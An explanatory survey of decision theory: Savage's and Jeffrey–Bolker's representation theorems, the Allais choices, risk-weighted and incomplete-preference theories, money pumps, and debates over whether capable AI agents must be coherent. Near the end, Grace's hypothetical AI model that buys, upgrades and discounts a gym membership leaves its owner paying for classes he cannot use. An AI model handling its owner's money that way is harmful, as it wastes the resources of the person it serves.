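The sure-thing principle plays the same role as independence, and P6 makes exact probabilities possible. Suppose the walker is about to toss a coin ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, and the walker doesn't care which one they bet on. If they prefer betting on rain to betting on a list of 307 sequences, but prefer betting on a list of 308 to betting on rain, their probability of rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3. More tosses would narrow the range further. Once Savage has the probabilities, he can use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to find the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's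 *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that he needs a further axiom if there are infinitely many outcomes.

The method works only if outcomes have the same utility in every state. Suppose the walker thinks the probability of rain is 1/3, and an extra $10 is worth twice as much to them in the rain because they will want a taxi. A bet that pays $10 if it rains is then worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and a bet that pays $10 if it stays dry is worth 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. The walker is indifferent between the bets, so an observer who assumes that $10 is worth the same in any weather will wrongly conclude that the walker thinks the probability of rain is 1/2.

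The usual remedy is to describe outcomes in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before an outing with friends. A bathing suit is worth more if the friends go to the beach, so "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" and "I bring a bathing suit to the tennis courts" should be separate outcomes.

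But this remedy conflicts with Savage's assumption that every outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. So there must be an act that results in bringing a bathing suit to the beach even when the friends go to the tennis courts. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that such acts are implausible. If total bliss for everyone is an outcome, some act has to bring it about even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity. An agent can't perform these acts, and it is hard to see why it should have preferences about them.

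Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call the constant-act assumption "highly problematic" and note that Savage didn't list it among his postulates. In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), they show that two constant acts are enough if one is better than the other and the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Their theory therefore still needs the assumption, but in a much weaker form.

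Savage's setup also needs states that don't depend on what the agent does. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat "I live to 80" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. The states would instead have to be something like the ways the smoker's body might react to tobacco. Steele and Stefánsson object that choosing suitable states requires knowing what the agent thinks its acts affect, although the theorem was meant to derive the agent's beliefs from its preferences.

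### The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem

Jeffrey avoids these problems by dropping the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, the agent has preferences among propositions, such as "it rains today" or "I take my umbrella", and each proposition has both a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the ways in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

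where p₁, p₂ and so on are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true, which together cover all the possibilities. For example, the desirability of an outing depends on how much the agent wants to go to the beach and to the tennis courts, and on how likely each is if there is an outing.

"We go to the beach or to the tennis courts" thus works much like a lottery between the two. Unlike a constant act, it never requires anything impossible, since each alternative can be true on its own. Jeffrey's theory also doesn't need states that are independent of the agent's acts, because its formula uses the probability of each alternative given the proposition being evaluated.

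In 1966 Bolker published the theorem that supports this approach. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy two new axioms. The first, averaging, requires that if two propositions can't both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks between them, or ties with both if they are equally desirable.

The second axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, and we join each by "or" to the same third proposition, which is incompatible with both and more desirable. If the agent is also indifferent between the two resulting propositions, the original two must be equally probable. Otherwise, the third proposition would have more weight when joined to the less probable one, and the agent would prefer that combination. Impartiality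 requires the test to give the same result whichever suitable third proposition we use. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom was less natural than averaging: "The axiom is there because we need it".

In exchange for dropping constant acts, the theorem gives up unique probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, with a desirability of −1 for rain and 1 for dry weather, so that the average is 0. For a suitable number λ, we can replace every probability P and desirability V as follows:

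P′ = P × (1 + λV)

V′ = V × (1 + λ) / (1 + λV)

If λ = 0.2, the probability of rain falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and its desirability falls to −1.5. The probability of dry weather rises to 0.6, and its desirability stays at 1. The average desirability is still 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0, and every proposition keeps its place in the ranking. The agent's preferences therefore fit both descriptions, although only the second gives dry weather a higher probability than rain.

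The probabilities are unique only if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can get. Otherwise we need more information. The philosopher James Joyce adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others, and proves that the probabilities are then unique. This doesn't help anyone who wants to define belief entirely in terms of preference, and Steele and Stefánsson suggest that this is one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

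### Rational requirements and structural assumptions

Some axioms are supposed to describe good reasoning, while others make the mathematics work. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, calls the second group "structural axioms that facilitate mathematical derivations". People defend transitivity, independence, the sure-thing principle and averaging as requirements of rationality, often by arguing that agents who violate them are vulnerable to money pumps. P5 and P6 are structural, since it isn't irrational to be indifferent among all your options or to be unable to divide the world into arbitrarily small events. Bolker's theorem makes a structural assumption similar to P6, that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones.

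An agent can violate a structural axiom and still maximise expected utility. If an animal only ever chooses between two feeding sites, its choices may fit the formula, but they also fit a huge range of utilities and probabilities. A rich set of options is mainly useful for narrowing that range.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also assumes that the agent can compare every possible lottery over every outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how this can fail, using an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, because that is fairer. Since she cares how the treat is allocated, one of the outcomes has to be "Abbie gets the treat without a draw". But no lottery can have this outcome as a prize, because winning it would involve a draw. The theorem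 allows outcomes to be whole histories, but some histories can't be prizes in the lotteries needed to measure their utility.

### How much of this is common sense?

Yudkowsky predicted that people will want some things more than others. Taken literally, this prediction is P5, the assumption that an agent strictly prefers at least one option to another. P5 is one of the weakest assumptions in any of these theorems.

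It is less clear whether the everyday claim includes transitivity. The philosopher John Broome argues that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. But Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer shows how ordinary preferences can be circular. The self-torturer is attached to a machine that delivers electric shocks at settings from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is agony. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and no one can feel the difference between neighbouring settings. He may prefer every step up to staying where he is, but would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with $10 million.

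Completeness assumes more than the everyday claim that agents want some things more than others, because an agent can do that and still be unable to compare many options. Steele and Stefánsson ask whether an agent should be able to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of 60. Someone who has no preference between these may not be indifferent. An indifferent person would prefer the literacy option if it made a third person literate, but many people would still have no preference.

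On the as-if reading, completeness seems to hold automatically, because the agent has to choose something. But the agent's choices can then violate transitivity. A person might choose two additional literate people over two additional 60-year-olds on Monday, and the two 60-year-olds over three additional literate people on Tuesday. They would certainly choose three additional literate people over two. If all these choices count as preferences, they form a cycle.

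The everyday claim doesn't include independence either. The cautious walker in the earlier example, who squared each probability before multiplying, took the umbrella when the chance of rain was 15%. Suppose we toss a fair coin before the walk. If it lands heads, the walker stays dry with free hands whatever they choose, and if tails, their choice takes effect. Taking the umbrella now scores 0.5² × 8 + 0.5² × 10 = 4.5. Going without gives a 0.925 chance of staying dry with free hands, which scores 0.925² × 10, or about 8.6. The walker now leaves the umbrella at home, although the coin added the same chance of the same outcome to both options.

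### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous challenge to independence. It involves two choices, with payoffs decided by a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between A, which pays $1 million for certain, and B, which has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million.

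| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $1 million for certain. They also choose D over C, since they will probably win nothing either way and the larger prize is only slightly less likely.

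No utility function fits both choices. If the agent prefers A to B, then

U($1m) > 0.89 U($1m) + 0.10 U($5m) + 0.01 U($0)

and subtracting 0.89 U($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 U($1m) > 0.10 U($5m) + 0.01 U($0)

If the agent prefers D to C, then

0.10 U($5m) + 0.90 U($0) > 0.11 U($1m) + 0.89 U($0)

and subtracting 0.89 U($0) from both sides gives

0.10 U($5m) + 0.01 U($0) > 0.11 U($1m)

These two results contradict each other, as the table shows. In each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so independence requires the agent to ignore those tickets. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B to D.

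Since the derivation works for any utilities, the pattern can't be due to each extra dollar being worth less than the last. Some theorists conclude that people who choose this way are making a mistake. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects this, arguing that wanting predictability is not incoherent. Counting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a different outcome from plain "nothing" also removes the contradiction, but doing this freely threatens to make the theory compatible with any choice. Other theorists have given up independence.

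### Theories with fewer axioms

McCarthy and colleagues report that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that the completeness axiom was an appropriate idealisation. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He showed that, without completeness, a single utility function can still agree with every strict preference the agent has, but it will also rank options that the agent leaves unranked.

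A set of utility functions can describe such an agent more accurately. The agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. Suppose a traveller's utility functions all assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, but assign Bangkok anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The traveller prefers Bangkok to a lottery between the other two cities if the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6, and prefers the lottery if the chance is above 0.8. In between, the traveller has no preference, and raising the chance from 0.70 to 0.71 doesn't create one.

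In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of representation, covering lotteries over a broad class of outcome spaces. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) includes a related result for preferences that satisfy independence but need not be complete, transitive or continuous.

These theories keep most of the mathematics but provide less guidance. If the chance of Cardiff is 0.7, Bangkok has the higher expected utility on some of the traveller's utility functions, and the lottery has the higher expected utility on others. A common minimal rule forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every function and better on at least one, so the traveller may choose either. A stricter rule selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. That is the lottery, which scores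 0.7 on every function, while Bangkok could score as little as 0.6. Steele and Stefánsson think this rule is arguably much too cautious, because it considers only each option's worst score.

Without the continuity axiom, an agent can give one goal absolute priority over others. In a lexicographic theory, an agent might first minimise the risk of catastrophe and consider other benefits only to break ties. Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches defend such a theory as a way to formalise the precautionary principle in climate policy. Stefánsson objects that it is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm to be avoided comes in degrees. In public health, for example, the smallest reduction in the priority harm would outweigh any other benefit, however large.

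In her risk-weighted theory, published in 2013, the philosopher Lara Buchak replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom, keeps essentially all of Savage's others, and proves a representation theorem. Besides utilities and probabilities, her agents have a risk function r, which determines how much weight they give to a chance of doing better. To evaluate a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

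Suppose that r(p) = p², and that the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. In the Allais choices, A scores 1. B has a 0.99 chance of paying at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of paying $5 million, so it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. C scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and D scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The agent therefore chooses A and D, as many people do. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximiser would choose B and D.

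This theory has odd consequences of its own. An agent can be indifferent between two options but prefer either one to a coin toss between them. With the same risk function, a guaranteed utility of 1 scores the same as an even chance of 4 or 0, since 0.5² × 4 = 1. But a coin toss between these two options scores only 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson's 2024 rival theory avoids this result and lets attitudes to risk vary with how much is at stake.

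Expected utility theory is the special case of Buchak's theory in which the risk function is r(p) = p. An observer who allows for other risk functions can describe more agents, but then has to infer each agent's attitude to risk from the same choices used to infer what it wants and expects.

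## Does breaking the axioms cost an agent anything?

Buchak's agents violate an axiom in an orderly way, so anyone who thinks they are irrational has to explain why. The usual explanation is that agents who violate the axioms sometimes throw away things they value. Hardly anyone wants to do that, so if the explanation works, the axioms follow from a premise much closer to common sense than they are.

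A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that loses money whatever happens. In both cases the agent follows a "dominated" strategy, meaning another available strategy would have been better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

### Going in circles

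*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She starts with a slice of mushroom, and the waiter charges one cent per swap. She swaps mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, which leaves her with the slice she started with and three cents less. A hundred rounds would cost her $3. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would have prevented this, so the argument doesn't favour one ranking over another.

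A diner who thinks ahead can escape this pump if she knows that the waiter will make exactly these three offers. She can predict that she would accept the last offer, so swapping pineapple for onion would lead her back to mushroom. She therefore stops at pineapple, having paid one cent for a slice she prefers to the one she had.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump that works even on people who think ahead. The diner again starts with mushroom. The waiter first offers to leave her alone if she pays him one cent. If she refuses, he will offer her onion for free, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her pineapple for free.

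She reasons backwards from the last offer. If the waiter offered pineapple, she would accept, because she prefers it to mushroom. Refusing onion would then get her pineapple, which she likes less, so she would accept the onion. Refusing to pay the cent would therefore get her onion. She prefers mushroom to onion, even at a cost of one cent, so she pays. She could have kept the mushroom slice for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she knows she wouldn't refuse them all. If her preferences also stay the same after small changes in how much money she has, Gustafsson can extend the sequence until she pays more than $1 million.

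### Betting on both sides

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. It will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and the same for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If its two probabilities were both 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both bets from it for $0.80 and collect $1. The agent is safe from both kinds of loss only if its probabilities add up to 1.

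Similar bets can guarantee a loss to an agent that breaks other rules of probability. Suppose the agent gives rain a probability of 0.6, and thunder a probability of 0.7 if it rains. The probability of rain with thunder should then be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but the agent puts it at 0.2. A bookmaker sells the agent ten bets that each pay $1 if it rains, for $6 in total. He buys ten $1 bets on rain with thunder from the agent for $2. He also sells the agent ten $1 bets on thunder for $7, refundable if it stays dry. The agent loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without thunder.

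Real bookmakers would never buy and sell at the same price, because a customer who can choose which side to take may know something they don't. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* acknowledges this and treats Dutch books as shorthand for a longer argument, which assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer. For example, an agent that weights rain and no rain by 0.6 each would give up one apple for 0.9 of an apple whatever the weather, because it would value the 0.9 at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08 apples. But this version assumes the agent already multiplies utilities by such weights, which is part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

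Dutch book arguments also constrain only an agent's beliefs. Someone with coherent probabilities can still make the Allais choices, which violate the independence axiom, so an argument for that axiom needs a separate money pump.

### Changing course after a coin toss

Yudkowsky builds an example from a simplified version of the Allais choices. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Imagine a switch with two settings, "safe" for the certain million and "risky" for the 90% chance of $5 million. It starts on "safe". Someone is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if tails, the player gets whatever the switch is set to.

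Before the toss, "safe" offers a 50% chance of $1 million and "risky" a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a cent to change the setting to "risky". If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another cent to change it back and ends up with the original setting, two cents poorer. If the coin lands heads, the player has still lost the first cent.

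Foresight doesn't help here either. In a version based on Gustafsson's pump for independence, the switch starts on "risky" and moving it is free. The player knows that after tails they would move it to "safe", so leaving it alone for now would give them a 50% chance of $1 million. They prefer a 45% chance of $5 million, even minus a cent, so they pay the cent to lock the switch on "risky". They could have had the same gamble for free by never moving the switch.

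*On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a player can violate independence without losing anything. The player has to decide before the toss to leave the switch on "risky", and then do so even when tails makes "safe" tempting. Edward McClennen developed this approach, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from the assumptions that agents carry out their plans and that they judge each choice only by what is still possible at that point. Resolute agents reject the second assumption, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability.

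Gustafsson objects that after tails the player prefers the certain million, all things considered, so sticking to the plan means acting against their own preference. If making the plan changes that preference, the player escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences the pump was supposed to discredit. The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised this objection in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. Its author replied that an agent can care about the whole trajectory, in which case its preference never changes. That reply defends the player's behaviour but makes the example a much weaker case against independence. If sticking to the plan is part of the outcome, the two choices no longer involve the same prizes, and the player may not be violating the axiom.

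In another March 2026 paper, *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, Adam Elga and Gustafsson extend the argument to people who dislike unknown odds. They argue that, under very general conditions, someone can pump money from any agent that cares whether the odds are known. Daniel Ellsberg's standard example of disliking unknown odds is an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

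### The agent that cannot compare

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Suppose a collector can't rank a Fabergé egg (A) against her long-lost wedding album (B). She prefers the egg with an extra dollar (A+) to the egg alone, but she still can't rank A+ against the album. Since she doesn't prefer A+ to B or B to A, she might swap A+ for B and then B for A, which would leave her a dollar worse off.

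*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) points out that her preferences never require her to make either swap. She can follow the rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+, she keeps the album when someone offers her the egg alone. She has no preference between the two, so refusing leaves her no worse off.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down option X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only by forbidding Y when the agent prefers Y to Z. But then the agent would also prefer X to Y and, by transitivity, X to Z. An agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

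A collector who follows this rule still has incomplete preferences in practice. Offered A+, A and B, she might take either A+ or B, and would never take A. An observer could describe this as indifference between A+ and B. But suppose she is offered A+, B and B+, where B+ is the album plus a dollar. An agent who was indifferent between A+ and B would certainly take B+, but the collector might still take A+.

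### Is there a theorem?

Thornley's broader complaint is that the mathematics doesn't prove what people say it does. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, the typical result is that if an agent's behaviour doesn't fit any consistent preference ordering, the agent must be following a dominated strategy. For expected utility, the corresponding theorem would show that any agent who can't be represented as maximising it is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley went through the theorems people usually cite and found none that shows this.

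The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't involve dominated strategies or show what happens to agents who violate their axioms. Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs, as does Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief satisfying certain conditions behave like probabilities.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for choosing actions based on observations avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Yudkowsky had named it as the real argument for expected utility, as far as he understood it. He had also written in a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that his own demonstrations were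 not proofs, only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

Commenters objected that Thornley's definition of "coherence theorem" was too narrow. They preferred Yudkowsky's looser one, on which a coherence theorem links the absence of a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour to a particular kind of consistency. By that standard there are plenty of coherence theorems, and one commenter thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's would surely count. Thornley didn't mind how people used the term, but replied that on any definition, either no coherence theorems exist or they don't support the conclusion that capable agents will maximise expected utility.

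The commenters are right that the title of Thornley's post sounds more sweeping than its contents, but the dispute about the word doesn't affect his main point. Anyone who argues that an agent that doesn't throw things away must maximise expected utility needs an argument for completeness, and none of these theorems provides one.

### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump with A+, A and B doesn't force anyone to lose anything, but constructs another that does. Suppose the collector has the egg and knows that a dealer will make her the following offers in order, stopping once she accepts one.

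| The dealer's offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| Pay $1 to be left alone | The egg, less $1 |
| Pay $2 to be left alone | The egg, less $2 |
| Swap the egg for the album | The album |
| Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | The album, less $1 |

If she refuses everything, she keeps the egg for free. Suppose that adding or subtracting a few dollars never helps her compare the egg with the album. Suppose also that she is cautious, in that she avoids any choice that might leave her with something worse than the alternative would and can't leave her with anything better.

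If she refused a straight swap for the album, she would end up with either the album less $1, which is worse than the album, or the egg, which she doesn't prefer to the album. Being cautious, she therefore accepts the straight swap. This means that when the dealer asks for $2, she is choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might choose either. So she pays the $1, because refusing might leave her with the egg less $2, which is worse than the egg less $1, and can't leave her with anything she prefers to the egg less $1.

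This argument needs ten premises, compared with six for the pump against circular preferences. The most important are:

- It is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.
- If a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational even if the situation never arises.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
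- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what is still possible, not on what the agent turned down earlier.

Thornley's rule conflicts with the last of these, Decision-Tree Separability. A collector who follows the rule would refuse the album minus $1 because she has already turned down the album, so she can safely refuse every offer.

In comments on Thornley's post, Gustafsson replied that the rule was a form of resolute choice that his book had already discussed. If the collector reaches the last offer, the straight swap is no longer available, so having turned it down is a sunk cost and shouldn't matter to her. He added that the desire to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, since an agent could avoid them equally well by having complete preferences.

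Gustafsson and Thornley are answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and his point about sunk costs has some force there, although the rule never makes the collector act against a preference. Thornley is mainly asking what capable agents will be like. For his purposes, it is enough that an agent with incomplete preferences could adopt the rule without losing anything, even if rationality doesn't require it.

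Gustafsson also relies on completeness in his arguments for full transitivity, for the version of independence that the representation theorem needs, and for continuity. His money pumps against cyclic preferences and the Allais pattern don't need it. For continuity he finds only "almost" a money pump. Someone who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar will pay the same fixed sum to remove a risk of death whether it is 1% or one in a billion. The payment makes them slightly safer, so it is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look fanatical.

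### A theorem without trades

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result that involves no trades or swindlers. At each time step the agent takes an action, which together with the world's current state fully determines the next state. A policy specifies an action for every combination of time and state. Only the state at some final time has value.

The theorem has two parts:

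- Some policies are not optimal for any values of the final states, except when every final state has the same value.
- These are exactly the policies whose revealed preferences are inconsistent between all the final states, either directly or through a chain of other final states.

A policy's revealed preference between two final states is inconsistent if the policy sometimes leads to one and sometimes to the other when both are reachable.

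Suppose a traveller can fly between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam every day, but always stays where she is. If she starts in Cardiff, she ends up there although she could have reached Bangkok, so her policy is optimal only if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok. If she starts in Bangkok, it is optimal only if Bangkok is at least as good as Cardiff. The same reasoning applies to Amsterdam, so her policy is optimal from every starting city only if all three are equally good.

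The general proof works backwards from the final time, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from it. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest such value. If it picks state x over y on one occasion and y over x on another, x and y must have the same value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If these equalities link all the final states, every final state has the same value. If a policy is only approximately optimal, coming within some small amount of the best achievable value, two final states with an inconsistent preference can differ in value by at most that amount.

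This answers people who think coherence matters only to those who meet swindlers, but it doesn't justify expected utility theory. The setting includes no uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof would fail if the agent were unsure which state it was in. The theorem also tests policies against numerical values, which already rank every pair of final states. A traveller who can't compare the three cities might also stay wherever she is, and by her own preferences she never ends up anywhere worse than she could have been. The theorem shows that no interesting utility function makes her policy optimal, but it doesn't show that she has lost anything.

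Wentworth and Lorell would reply that coherence is about revealed preferences, which a system has regardless of how it works inside. But the traveller's inconsistent choices are a loss only if she would rather have been somewhere else. In their setting, a policy can also depend only on the time and the current state, which excludes Thornley's rule unless the state records the options the agent has turned down.

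### What these arguments take for granted

All these arguments make assumptions about the agent and its surroundings, in addition to the axiom they defend.

- **The agent counts something as a loss.** The diner must prefer having a cent to not having it, and must not enjoy the swapping itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The passenger wanted a trip to Paris. Gustafsson deals with such cases by restricting what a rational agent may care about: caring for its own sake about whether one has been money-pumped, for example, is irrational. That is an assumption about the content of preferences, which the axioms leave open.
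- **The agent can foresee its later choices, or its losses may have another explanation.** If the diner doesn't know what the waiter will offer next, she may lose money because he is better informed, not because her preferences are defective. Gustafsson therefore gives his agents complete knowledge of the offers to come. But an agent with that much foresight can also make a plan and stick to it, so he needs Decision-Tree Separability as well.
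- **Someone or something offers the trades.** It need not be a person. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example is someone who prefers each of three Californian cities to the last, in a circle, and wastes money on taxis. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem the environment provides the choices. Gustafsson doesn't need the offers to be likely, since he thinks that whether someone is rational can't depend on the luck of whom they meet. For anyone asking what incoherence actually costs, their likelihood matters a great deal.

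### Would capable agents avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales considers this practical question for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least roughly human cognitive abilities. He examines the argument that developers will work hard to make such systems competent, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent. He thinks the argument supports a much weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it.

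Successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences then form a cycle, even if each member's are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

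Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. To exploit an agent's circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Most people who take advantage of others do it by lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market, and a perfectly coherent agent is just as vulnerable to these methods.

Immunity also has downsides. Effort spent on making preferences coherent could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly also takes too much computation if the agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C would use resources to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers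 C, so it would see this as using resources to make things worse.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects competitive pressure to push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. The circular-preference pump supports this modest prediction well. A delivery company that keeps sending vans in circles will notice the money it loses on fuel, but it won't lose money from an inconsistent preference between two contracts that nobody offers it.

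Grace also defends a claim about pressure against an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who pointed out that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that an agent can look coherent from the outside but be incoherent inside. She imagines an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it for $2 more to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes.

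An observer could invent preferences that this sequence satisfies perfectly. But suppose the assistant actually just wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time it compares them. It then has a reason to change, because it is giving away money it would rather keep. Grace identifies three ways this change could happen: the agent corrects itself, its makers or a selection process correct it, or more coherent competitors do better. She expects the reformed agent to resemble the original but waste less, and so pursue its goals more effectively.

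Grace's argument assumes that the agent has internal preferences separate from its behaviour, which is more than the as-if reading assumes. She also admits that it isn't clear whether a truly incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and by its own comparisons neither swap leaves it worse off. An observer sees that it has lost a dollar, but the agent can treat this as a reason to change only if its preference for more money outweighs the comparisons that led to the loss.

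No one knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, either. Grace notes that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years and still choose in the Allais pattern.

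## If preferences can range over whole histories, is any behaviour ruled out?

The diner who paid three cents to swap pizza toppings until she was back at her first one lost something only if the outcome is a slice and some cash. If the outcome is the whole evening, including every swap, she may have got the outcome she wanted. In 2018, Shah generalised this point by giving a method for fitting a utility function to anything that acts, so expected utility theory may not rule out any behaviour.

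### A utility function for anything

Shah starts from a system's policy, a rule specifying what the system does after every possible sequence of observations and actions. Shah then assigns 1 point to each step that follows this policy and 0 to each step that doesn't. The system's own policy earns a point at every step, and any other policy earns less.

A commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that this can fail if some histories end sooner than others. Suppose a machine always presses button A, and pressing A first shuts everything down after three steps, while pressing B first would keep everything running for ten. Pressing A throughout earns three points. Pressing B once and then A nine times would earn nine, so the machine's actual behaviour isn't optimal. The commenter suggested giving no further points once a history departs from that behaviour. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed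 histories never end, in which case either version works.

The simplest way to build in this correction is to score complete histories, with 1 for every history in which the system follows its policy from start to finish and 0 for all the others. If π is the policy and h stands for each complete history in turn, then

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h) = 1

because every history that π can produce scores 1. The expected utility of any other policy is the probability that it never departs from π, which can't be more than 1. So the system maximises expected utility, whatever its probabilities are.

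Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. A machine that sits still also counts as maximising expected utility, since we can assign utility 1 to the histories in which it sits still and 0 to the rest. None of these systems seems to want anything in the ordinary sense. Nobody can exploit them, because there is nothing they would rather have.

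Shah was objecting to the argument that a highly capable AI system would avoid dominated strategies, so it would maximise expected utility, and so it would pursue goals in the single-minded way that worries people. Shah replied that the last step fails, because the twitching robot also maximises expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace allows that the twitching robot might be "a creature of more refined tastes" that cares about whole histories.

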